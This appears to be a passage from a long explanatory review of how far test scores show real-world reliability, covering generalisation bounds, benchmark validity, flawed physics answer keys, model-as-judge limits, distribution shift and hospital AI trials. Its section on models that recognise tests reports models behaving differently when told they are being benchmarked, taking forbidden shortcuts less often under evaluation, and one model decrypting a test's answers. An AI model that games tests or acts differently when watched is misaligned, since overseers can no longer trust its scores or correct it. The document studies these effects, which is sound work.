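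*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) supports the idea that simplicity comes partly from the networks' structure. It considers a learner that picks at random, with no preference, among all the weight settings that fit the training data. If a small network of width w and depth d can explain the data, the paper proves that a network of width W and depth D chosen this way has an expected error of roughly wdWD/n for n examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. A large network has about W²D weights, so when W is much greater than wd, this error is far lower than a count of weights would suggest.

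A large network can reproduce a small one in an enormous number of ways, because most of its weights then hardly matter. Weight settings that generalise well therefore greatly outnumber those that fit the data but generalise badly. Earlier proofs covered only networks that were shallow or had weights from a discrete set.

Nobody could run this learner in practice, and the proof assumes that a small network explains the data. The theorem also allows for wrong labels, but if a fixed share of them is wrong, the error bound is roughly that share times the network's width, W. For a network 1,000 units wide, the bound is of little use unless the share is well below one in 1,000.

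Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal look for simplicity in a trained language model's internal activity. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes this activity with a few active features from a large dictionary. If P of the dictionary's m features are enough for nearly all inputs, there are at most (em/P)ᴾ ways to choose them, so a union bound can cover every choice. The method gave non-vacuous bounds for two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B, from about 50,000 text samples.

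However, the samples were held out, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the model's loss would give a tighter bound. They prefer their own bound because it links generalisation to the structure of the model's internal activity. But a quantity can appear in a valid bound without causing good generalisation.

### Training-set bounds compared with testing

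Zhu and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem for prompts that played no part in training or choosing the model, and in that version all the terms with C disappear. For 4,096 fresh prompts with 64 answers each, the margin is 2.4 points. The student's margin in mathematics was 10.9 points, although it drew on 456,285 training prompts. If less than 1 per cent of those prompts had been set aside, the guarantee would have been much tighter and would have worked for the teacher too.

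This is typical. Suppose the email provider can either hold out a fifth of its labelled messages for testing or train on all of them and use the description-length bound. At 95 per cent confidence, the description-length bound has the smaller margin only if the filter can be described in at most 21 bits, however many messages there are. If the provider holds out 1 per cent instead, the limit is 526 bits. The compressed students in Zhu and colleagues' experiments needed between 3,426 and 7,987 bits.

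A training-set bound can still be useful when labelled data are very scarce. If a hospital has only 200 labelled scans of a rare disease, holding out 40 gives a margin of 21 points and leaves 160 for training. If the hospital adapts an existing model by choosing among a million settings (about 20 bits), it can train on all 200 scans and get a similar margin, and the model may be more accurate because it has learned from more scans.

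Gastpar and colleagues see a different purpose for bounds. A held-out score measures one model after training, whereas a good theory would predict how learning methods behave under many conditions and help people design better ones. According to Nagarajan and Kolter, such a theory's bounds for neural networks should be small, apply to the network as trained, fall as the training set grows, rise when labels are random, and vary with the network's width and depth as the real error does. No bound known in 2019 met all of these criteria.

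Some of the techniques are already useful in engineering. Developers often store a network's weights with less precision so that it needs less memory to run, and want to know whether this has made it worse. Bazinet and colleagues used their disagreement bound and unlabelled text to show that storing each weight in 4 bits raised the error rate of two small language models by at most about 2 percentage points. The method worked even though both the original and 4-bit versions were far too large for a useful compression bound.

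## What does a benchmark score show beyond the benchmark itself?

Hoeffding's inequality and the generalisation bounds limit a model's average error on new items, provided the new items come from the same source as the old ones. People usually want to conclude more than that, for example by treating a score on 200 physics questions as a measure of how good a model is at physics. Statistics alone can't justify that conclusion, because it also depends on whether the questions represent physics and whether the official answers are right.

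### From a score to a wider claim

Psychologists have long faced the same problem. An employer who hires people by their scores on an intelligence test assumes that completing number sequences has something to do with the job. The validity of such an inference is the degree to which evidence and stated assumptions support it. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt this idea from Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, who treats validity as a property of the conclusion and not of the test. A single score can therefore be good grounds for one conclusion and poor grounds for another. They write the argument as

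M(F) ∧ A → I,

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is the added assumptions and I is the inference. The method has four steps:

1. State the intended conclusion and how far it reaches.
2. List conditions under which the conclusion would follow from the scores.
3. Collect evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports, then check it again.

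A broader conclusion needs stronger conditions. To make these easier to find, Freiesleben and Zezulka break large conclusions into five kinds of smaller inference.

| Inference | Conclusion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model would score about the same on more data of this kind | The test data are independent of the model, i.i.d. and numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It would do about as well on other benchmarks for the task | Performance is stable across related problems and data, and one metric is informative about others |
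| Conceptualisation | It performs this well at the task in general | The problem, the data and the metric all capture what the task involves |
| Predictability | No model could do better | The models are varied, the data are plentiful and the data include the relevant features |
| Decision | People should act on the score in a certain way | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits, treats groups fairly and has no harmful side effects |

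Kane compares such inferences to the spans of a bridge. If one span fails, the conclusion fails with it, however strong the others are.

ImageNet's scoring rule shows how conceptualisation can fail even when generalisation succeeds. About a fifth of its photographs could reasonably have more than one label, but each has only one official label. The ImageNet competition therefore let a model make five guesses and counted the answer as correct if any matched the official label. For a photograph of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" would earn full marks. A model that guessed two other breeds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign would get nothing, even if the picture showed a dog sitting in a street. Testing on more photographs would make the score more precise but would not correct this flaw in the scoring rule.

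### Are life outcomes unpredictable?

The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 shows the whole method at work on a scientific question. Researchers had interviewed more than 4,200 American families six times over 15 years. The challenge was to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the household had suffered material hardship. The organisers received 160 entries, from conventional statistics to machine learning, and scored each as

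1 − (the model's mean squared error) / (the mean squared error of predicting the training average for everyone).

The score is the share of squared error a model removes compared with predicting the average for everyone, so a perfect model scores 1 and one that does no better than the average scores 0. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether a parent had lost a job. Because so many different methods had predicted poorly, some researchers asked whether life outcomes are inherently unpredictable.

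Freiesleben and Zezulka find the generalisation inference well supported, because the test used interview data that nobody outside the project had yet seen. It was less clear which model was best, since the top model for predicting grades changed more than half the time when researchers resampled the test data. But this hardly affects the conclusion, because every model did badly.

It is less certain that predictions would be as weak for other outcomes and populations. Studies of reoffending and long-term unemployment also report weak predictions, but one study of people in their forties reached 0.53 on the same scale for the logarithm of hourly wages. The survey used in the challenge also concentrated on unmarried parents in large US cities, who are poorer than average, and lives change quickly at 15.

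The inference about predictability is the weakest. The data had 12,942 features for 4,242 families, or about three features per family, so a better model might exist that nobody could find with so few examples. The predictions may also have been poor because the data lacked relevant information. Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the children and their families, concentrating on teenagers whose grades the models had predicted badly. Some survey answers were too coarse or wrongly recorded. One girl did better than predicted because of support from people outside her immediate family, which the survey had not asked about. Other children's lives had changed after the survey. Only this last kind of error suggests a limit that a better survey could not remove.

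Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude only that, with the data usually available, one can predict many life outcomes better than chance but not well, particularly for young people in disadvantaged groups. This conclusion is still useful to a government considering allocating help based on such predictions, and it doesn't depend on whether lives are unpredictable in principle.

### How language-model benchmarks support their claims

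Many benchmarks for language models are meant to measure something that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning or harmlessness. Psychologists call this a construct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) examines how well benchmark creators connect the construct to the test. In GSM8K, for example, the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the official one.

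The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model cut these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read them, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a standard set of questions about each. Two people independently coded a random sample of 46 articles. Their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate.

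About 78 per cent of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and at least 81 per cent relied partly on exact matching. Only 16 per cent of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53 per cent gave some evidence that the benchmark measured the intended construct.

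The choice of questions can limit what a benchmark score shows in ways that are easy to miss. Contestants in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, may not use calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's AIME score might not indicate how well it would do with larger numbers.

One way to test a construct is to compare benchmarks with each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on several tests of mathematical reasoning should rise and fall together across models (convergent validity). They should also correlate less strongly with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity), since otherwise it would be hard to say that the tests measured mathematics in particular. Only 35 per cent of the articles in Bean and colleagues' review compared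 their benchmark with others on similar phenomena.

The review covers what researchers reported. A benchmark can be a good measure even if its creators never argued that it was, but its users then have to make that argument themselves.

### When the answer key is wrong

Low scores need the same scrutiny as high ones. Experts spent an average of more than 40 hours reviewing each problem in CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, attributes models' very low scores on it to its difficulty. But physicists who used the best models in their work often found them very capable. To explain the discrepancy, Ansari, Sun and colleagues had experts check six physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026).

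The team took 502 questions from four of the benchmarks and selected the 250 on which the automatic grader had rejected every answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, then one of the leading models. Doctoral students in physics decided whether the benchmark, the grader or the model was at fault. Two students reviewed 196 of the questions and agreed on 71 per cent of those, and a third student settled the disagreements. They blamed the benchmark in 143 cases, the grader in 95 and the model in only 12.

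The 143 flawed questions include both wrong answer keys and badly posed questions, and Ansari and colleagues don't count the two separately. One wrong key gave −√2 for a ratio of two quantities that can't be negative. The model found the correct answer, 2 − √2. PHYBench provides an example of a grader error. Its program compares the written form of two expressions, and it gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent (√6/18)P.

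Experts checked every selected question in CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, whether or not the model had failed it, and repaired the flawed ones where they could. CMT-Benchmark is a set of problems about the physics of solids and liquids. One CritPt problem required an energy but did not specify which of two common conventions to use, although the results differ by a factor of four. The table gives GPT-5.6-Sol's average score over repeated attempts. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions.

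| Benchmark | Flawed questions found | Questions before and after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 13 | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 21 of 56 checked | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

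Some of the increases are more convincing than others. On HLE-Physics, the students reviewed only questions that the model had failed, and the team removed those found to be flawed. A score of 47.3 per cent on 202 questions is equivalent to about 95.5 correct answers. If the 86 removed questions had contributed nothing to that total, the same answers would give 82 per cent on the remaining 116. Removing failures could therefore account for the whole rise. That is legitimate if all 86 questions were flawed, but the students could see an AI-written preliminary review, which may have influenced some of their decisions. Ansari and colleagues reply that in many cases the model had solved the problem correctly and the answer key was wrong, so the removed questions were not simply too hard for it.

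CMT-Benchmark gives better evidence, because the experts kept 49 of its 50 questions and the team used the same grader before and after the repairs. CritPt is harder to interpret because its official answers are secret, so the experts worked out their own. Marked against those answers, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6 per cent on 56 of the problems before any repairs, compared with 32.3 per cent on all 70 on the public leaderboard. Most of the gap must therefore come from how the answers were obtained and marked, but outsiders cannot compare the two answer keys. Anthropic separately asked experts to correct 31 CritPt problem statements, and its Claude Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4 per cent.

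Even if the exact figures are uncertain, the audit shows that a benchmark can seriously understate what a model can do. Collecting more questions of the same quality would have reduced the statistical uncertainty in the score without correcting this error.

### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

The marking scheme can also affect how models behave, if developers train them to score well. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a language model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. They argue that such false but plausible answers persist partly because most benchmarks reward guessing.

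Suppose a benchmark gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, the model scores p points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly without guessing. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40, gets about 10 right and scores about 70. The second model ranks higher, although it gave about 30 false answers and the first gave none.

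Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its scoring guide could still favour a fairly good answer containing a falsehood. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than a stated fraction t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. The expected score for answering is then

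p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.5, a mistake costs 1 point, so the model that guesses falls from 70 to 40 while the cautious one keeps its 60. With t at 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points.

Some school examinations have used similar penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want them in the main benchmarks, because a separate test for false answers would have little influence if all prominent rankings still rewarded guessing. They also want each question to state the threshold. The right penalty depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which varies between users, but a model can adapt to any threshold it is given.

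The arithmetic proves that right-or-wrong grading favours guessing. Measuring how much of current models' false output comes from this incentive would require training similar models under different grading schemes. But the arithmetic still means that a user who can't easily check answers should be wary of choosing a model by accuracy alone.

### Using one model to grade another

Exact matching fails when good answers can take many forms, and expert graders are expensive, so developers often use a language model as the judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that this can give badly wrong results when the tested models are better than the judge.

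Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes–no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right plus 15 more, so their true scores are 85 and 95. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks correct answers wrong and wrong answers correct. It therefore gives model A 95 and model B 85, which reverses their ranking.

High agreement with human graders doesn't rule this out. If a judge agrees with them on 85 per cent of answers, its average score for a model may still be 15 points too high or too low. If two models differ by 2 points, the judge is certain to rank them correctly only if it agrees with the graders on more than 99 per cent of each model's answers, unless we can assume something about its errors.

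Statistical methods can correct the bias. Humans grade a small random sample, and the difference between their scores and the judge's scores on that sample shows how far to adjust the judge's average over a much larger set. If the judge can grade as many answers as one likes, each human grade becomes worth

1/(1 − ρ²)

ordinary ones, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the tested model, ρ² can't exceed one half. The method can then at best halve the number of human grades. A test that needed 1,000 of them would still need at least 500.

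Using one model to judge another saves a limited amount of human grading, even in a favourable case. Suppose that the judge and the model are each right on 90 of 100 yes–no questions and never wrong on the same one. The judge rejects all 10 of the model's wrong answers, but it also rejects 10 correct ones. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the correct grades, ρ², is then 0.44, and each human grade combined with the judge's verdicts is as informative as 1.8 human grades alone. In experiments on two benchmarks, a judge rarely cut the number of human grades needed by more than half, and did so only when a leading model judged a much weaker one.

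Ansari and colleagues also used a language model to mark the corrected physics tests. But the model had an expert's answer to compare with, so it didn't need to solve the problems itself.

### One ranking from many tasks

A general-purpose model has no single task, so many benchmarks combine dozens of tasks into one ranking. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare such a benchmark to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. In the 1950s the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more candidates can meet a few reasonable conditions at once. One condition is that the order of two candidates should not depend on a third.

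Zhang and Hardt give an example in which a benchmark of nine tasks ranks three models by how often each beats another model on a task. They then add a fourth model, D.

| Tasks | Order without D | Order with D |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 5–7 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 8–9 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Without model D, models A and B tie with 10 wins each, and C has 7. Adding D gives B 19 wins and A 16, because B beats D on all nine tasks and A beats it on only six. B now leads, although A, B and C rank in the same order as before on every task.

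Averaging scores instead of counting wins lets label noise in one task change which model ranks first. Suppose model A leads model B by 10 points on one task and trails by 8 on another, so A is ahead by 1 point on average. If someone replaces half the labels in the first task with random ones, A still wins that task, but only by about 5 points, and B moves ahead on average.

Zhang and Hardt studied 18 benchmarks and found that the more a benchmark's tasks differed in how they ranked models, the more the final ranking could shift with irrelevant changes, such as adding weaker models. On HELM, adding weaker models changed the order of the best ones. A benchmark could avoid this by using tasks that all produce the same ranking, but it would then measure little more than a single task does. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt concludes that the stable rankings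 of the ImageNet years do not extend to multi-task benchmarks for language models. For a particular use, a model's results on the most similar tasks are therefore a better guide than its overall rank.

### Exam questions and open-ended work

After correction, GPT-5.6-Sol scored between 79 and 95 per cent on all six physics benchmarks. Ansari and colleagues also set agents built on GPT models to work on several open problems in theoretical physics. The agents had not fully solved any of them by September 2026. This contrast is suggestive, but open problems are a very hard test, since no physicist has solved them either.

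Most paid work is easier than an open research problem but less clearly specified than an exam. A client who hires a freelancer often leaves out details and expects the worker to ask about them or make a sensible choice. The experts who repaired the physics questions added the missing conventions until each question had only one possible answer. This was the right way to test whether the model could solve well-posed problems, but it removed the ambiguity that a client's request would still contain.

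Some of the model's remaining errors, such as answering a different question from the one asked, would also matter at work. In one problem, it correctly found the three numbers 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts, but then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves. Extrapolating from an exam score to such work requires evidence that models that do well on the questions also do well on complete jobs, but fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed contained complete real-world tasks.

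## Does reliability in testing carry over to actual use?

The email provider tested its filter on 2,000 past messages, but users will judge it by how it handles future mail. If the distribution of mail has changed by then, Hoeffding's inequality and the generalisation bounds put no limit on the filter's errors. Grote and colleagues note that research on such changes is therefore mostly experimental.

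### Why conditions change

In *Beyond generalization*, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) call a model's performance robust if it stays within a stated tolerance under a stated range of changes. The right tolerance depends on the use. A model that supports clinical decisions needs a tighter one than a model that filters out emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

A natural distribution shift happens when the environment changes for reasons unrelated to the model. In tests, a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina matched certified eye specialists, but in a field study in Thailand it couldn't grade many of the photographs because of poor lighting. The environment can also change over time. A model that learned in 2020 to recognise COVID-19 by a dry cough and loss of smell would have done worse by late 2022, because newer variants caused these symptoms less often.

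Using a model can also change the data. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model that estimated loan applicants' risk of default. It treated social groups fairly at first, but after a few months, the more privileged applicants had learned to game it, and marginalised groups faced higher interest rates. Retraining the model on the new applications may only restart the process. Stable states, in which a model predicts well and causes no further change, exist only under very demanding conditions.

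In shortcut learning, a model learns to rely on details that are irrelevant to its task, and a new setting exposes this weakness. One model diagnosed pneumonia partly from details such as hooks at the edges of X-ray images. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought were cancerous. A test set from the same source contains the same ink, so the shortcut raises the test score. The errors appear when the model is used on lesions that no doctor has marked.

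An attacker can alter a model's input to cause an error. Researchers disabled a vision system for self-driving cars by placing a coloured patch in the scene, and others made a classifier label moles as malignant by adding noise that people can't see. An attack designed for one model often works on another, so the attacker may not need access to the target's internal settings. Most defences stop only certain attacks, and some reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. However, a few methods can prove that a model resists very small changes.

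A hospital can check for a natural shift by testing the model on its own photographs before using it. That test can't detect changes that begin only after people respond to the model, and average performance on ordinary photographs is a poor guide to what an attacker could do.

### A theorem for a new setting

Learning theory does have a result for changed data. Suppose the provider has trained a filter h on its current users' mail and wants to offer it to a new user, whose mail is different and has no labels yet. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for this case. Leaving out the allowance for sampling error, it is

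R_new(h) ≤ R_old(h) + D + λ.

R_old and R_new are the expected errors on old and new mail. D is the largest difference, for any pair of filters in the class, between how often the two disagree on old mail and how often they disagree on new mail. λ is the lowest total of old and new error that any single filter in the class achieves. Suppose h mislabels 2 per cent of the old mail, D is 3 percentage points, and the filter with the lowest total error mislabels 1 per cent of each kind, so that λ is 2 points. Then h mislabels at most 7 per cent of the new user's mail.

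The proof compares h with that best shared filter, h*:

1. When h is wrong about a new message, either h* is wrong too or the two filters disagree. The new error of h is therefore at most the new error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on new mail.
2. Their rate of disagreement on new mail is at most D above their rate on old mail.
3. When they disagree about an old message, one of them is wrong. Their rate of disagreement on old mail is therefore at most the sum of their old errors.

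Adding these up gives the bound, since the two errors of h* together make λ.

The provider can estimate D without labels by training a classifier to tell old mail from new. The worse the best such classifier does, the more alike the two settings are for the filters in question. The estimate needs a lot of mail, though. For straight-line filters, the theorem's allowance for sampling error is about 32 points even with 10,000 messages from each setting.

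No amount of unlabelled mail is enough to determine λ, and an example adapted from *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that λ can be large even when D is small. A filter can use only the length of a message, and flags everything shorter than some cut-off. The current users' messages all have odd lengths, spread evenly from 1 to 1,999 characters, and are all legitimate. The new user's messages have even lengths from 2 to 2,000 and are all spam. Any filter of this kind flags nearly the same share of both sets, so D is only 0.1 points. A filter that flags nothing is right about all the old mail and wrong about every new message. Raising the cut-off to catch more of the new spam blocks at least as much of the old legitimate mail, so λ is 100 per cent.

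The rule that odd lengths are legitimate and even lengths are spam holds for both sets of mail. This is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct label for any given input does not. Many methods for adapting models assume covariate shift, but that assumption doesn't help here. If the new user's messages were all legitimate, the provider would have the same data, and the same filter would make no errors. No method can distinguish the two cases without at least one new label. Ben-David and colleagues prove that, even under covariate shift, neither a small D nor a small λ is enough on its own. They also show that a common remedy, giving more weight to the old examples that most resemble the new ones, can greatly reduce errors in one problem and greatly increase them in another that looks the same from the available data.

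The provider may still have good reasons to believe that λ is small, such as that people mostly agree on what spam is. But these reasons come from knowledge of email, not from the bound. To check them, the provider needs labelled mail from the new user, and with that mail it can measure the filter's new error directly, without using D or λ. With 200 labelled messages, Hoeffding's margin for that measurement is 9.6 points.

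New labels can also improve the filter. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training on a few messages the new user has marked and many old ones, with a separate weight for each group. The best weights depend on how many messages are in each group and how different the two settings are.

### Same test score, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues found that two models trained in the same way often fail in different ways, so a change in the data can't be the whole problem. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

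In epidemic forecasting, two versions of a model can fit the early data equally well but predict very different peaks. In a standard model, each infected person at first infects β others a day and stays infectious for T days. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/T, so forecasters can estimate only that difference from early data. The rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and T = 10 and when β = 1.2 and T = 1. But the first version predicts that 30 per cent of the population will be infectious at the peak, and the second predicts 1.5 per cent.

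D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. On average, the copies labelled 75.9 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points across copies. On heavily pixelated versions, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones.

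Pixelation lowered every copy's accuracy far more than an unlucky seed did, so underspecification explains only a small part of the failure in this experiment. But average accuracy can hide larger differences between copies. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied settings and positions, the copies had similar accuracy, but two of them typically disagreed on about half the pictures. They disagreed on about a quarter of the ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object.

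The effect also appeared in a medical model meant for real use. The researchers trained ten versions of a classifier for diabetic eye disease and tested them on photographs from a type of camera not in the training data. Accuracy varied more between versions on these photographs than on the standard test set. Two versions gave similarly well-calibrated risk estimates for the four familiar camera types but clearly different ones for the new type. There were only 287 photographs from the new type, but the researchers calculated that chance alone was unlikely to explain the extra variation.

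Language models with similar test scores also differed in how much they relied on stereotypes. A hundred versions of one model identified the person a pronoun referred to with between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent accuracy. But on sentences designed to reveal stereotypes, the correlation between their answers and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Choosing among them by test score would in effect leave their reliance on stereotypes to chance.

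D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which include separate scores for subgroups, scores on deliberately altered data, and comparisons of paired inputs that should get the same answer. A model that passes on an ordinary test set can fail these tests, but they cover only the differences someone thought to look for.

### Models that recognise tests

All these tests assume that a model behaves the same way during a test as it would in use on the same kind of task. This assumption is safe for a spam filter, but a large language model may detect that it is being tested, and its output can depend on that.

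*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records from tests and real use and asked which were which. All 12 did well above chance, and each developer's newest model did better than its older ones. The best model would rate a random test record as more likely to be a test than a random real one about 89 per cent of the time. In the domain adaptation bound's terms, such a model is itself a classifier that separates tests from real use, so testers can't assume that the two are alike for it.

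A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that recognition unprompted, and the evidence on behaviour is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured how often models took a forbidden shortcut in one planted situation. Adding one line that described the situation as part of a benchmark cut the rate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 per cent but hardly changed it for the previous version. peralice calls the result tentative. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they state that they are being tested.

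Models can also behave worse in tests than in actual use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' responses to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose improved its results, while giving it a false purpose made them worse. The models may therefore have done badly partly because they had guessed the purpose wrongly.

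A model that recognises a test can also get a misleading score for ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised a public test of web research and decrypted the answers. In those cases, its scores did not measure how well it could find information.

Recognising a test can raise or lower a model's scores, so testers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. They need to know its effect on each model and test, which developers don't always publish. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that recognition appeared to influence a choice in 43 per cent of audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. But according to cheema, Anthropic published little about how, or how much, the behaviour changed. *Evaluation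 Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test. OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use, which requires data from real use.

### Evidence from hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model's measured performance fell in a new setting. Epic, a US maker of hospital records software, built the model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). Epic had reported that the model would rank a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it 76 to 83 per cent of the time. In Michigan it did so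 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18 per cent of all stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only about one alert in eight was correct. The study measured the drop but did not isolate its cause, which could have been a difference in patients, record-keeping or the definition of sepsis. Any hospital with suitable records could have run the same check before relying on the alerts.

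Wong and colleagues also counted the patients for whom an alert could have made a difference. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics promptly. Doctors were already treating most of the others it flagged. A correct prediction helps a patient only if it changes what someone does, and a test of predictions can't measure that.

A randomised trial can test whether an AI system's reliability carries over to actual use. In *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, Ratti and Zuchowski use Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening as an example of drug-style testing for AI. The trial included about 106,000 women. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. For the other half, an AI system rated each mammogram's risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest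 risk.

Screening with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and radiologists had 44 per cent fewer readings to do. False alarms were about equally common in both groups. The latest results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, cover interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. That is 12 per cent fewer, but the data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. This met the trial's aim of showing that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse, but it doesn't establish that AI support prevents interval cancers. The trial also has not shown whether AI support saves lives.

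These figures describe screening decisions, which depended on the AI system, the radiologists and the rules for dividing the work between them. Suppose the system marks 15 cancers that a radiologist would have missed. If the radiologist dismisses ten of the marks, the programme finds only five more cancers, even though the system was right about all 15. With different radiologists, or a rule that let the system clear low-risk images alone, the same predictions could lead to different results. The trial therefore supports using this system under these arrangements, but gives only indirect evidence about the accuracy of the system's own ratings.

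Utah is collecting evidence in another way, through a state-approved pilot that began in October 2026. An AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions, choosing from a short list of skin treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews each decision afterwards. After that, a physician reviews only a weekly sample.

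These reviews test the system on the patients it treats, so nobody has to assume that a test set resembles them. The early approvals also limit the harm from a mistake while the system's error rate is still uncertain. But the pilot as described has no comparison group, so the reviews can show which prescriptions a physician disagrees with, not whether patients' skin improves more or less than it would under a doctor's care.

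### How far the comparison with drugs goes

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that doctors already prescribe many drugs whose mechanisms are unclear, relying on trials that link the drugs to a benefit. Learned models are also opaque and rest on statistical associations without a theory behind them, so perhaps trials can justify relying on them too.

Ratti and Zuchowski accept the comparison with drugs but think it supports a weaker conclusion. Being opaque and lacking a theory doesn't make something suitable for trials. Experience showed that trials work for drugs despite these problems, but that doesn't establish that they work as well for learned models. Ratti and Zuchowski therefore treat drug testing as a source of research ideas rather than a procedure to copy.

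The idea Ratti and Zuchowski find most useful is that drug development produces information as well as a drug. A molecule is a treatment only at certain doses, on a certain schedule and for certain patients, and researchers discover these limits gradually. They want developers of learned models to produce a similar record of the conditions under which each model works (including its users, equipment and input data), the measures of its performance, and its intended purpose. A hospital could then compare its own conditions with those in the record, much as a doctor judges whether a patient resembles the people in a drug trial.

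Such a record would have made some of the failures above easier to foresee, because a clinic could have seen that its lighting or cameras differed from those in the tests. But a hospital can match every listed condition and still differ in how its inputs relate to the correct answers, which λ measures. The record helps identify where a local test is most needed, but the test itself requires labelled local cases.

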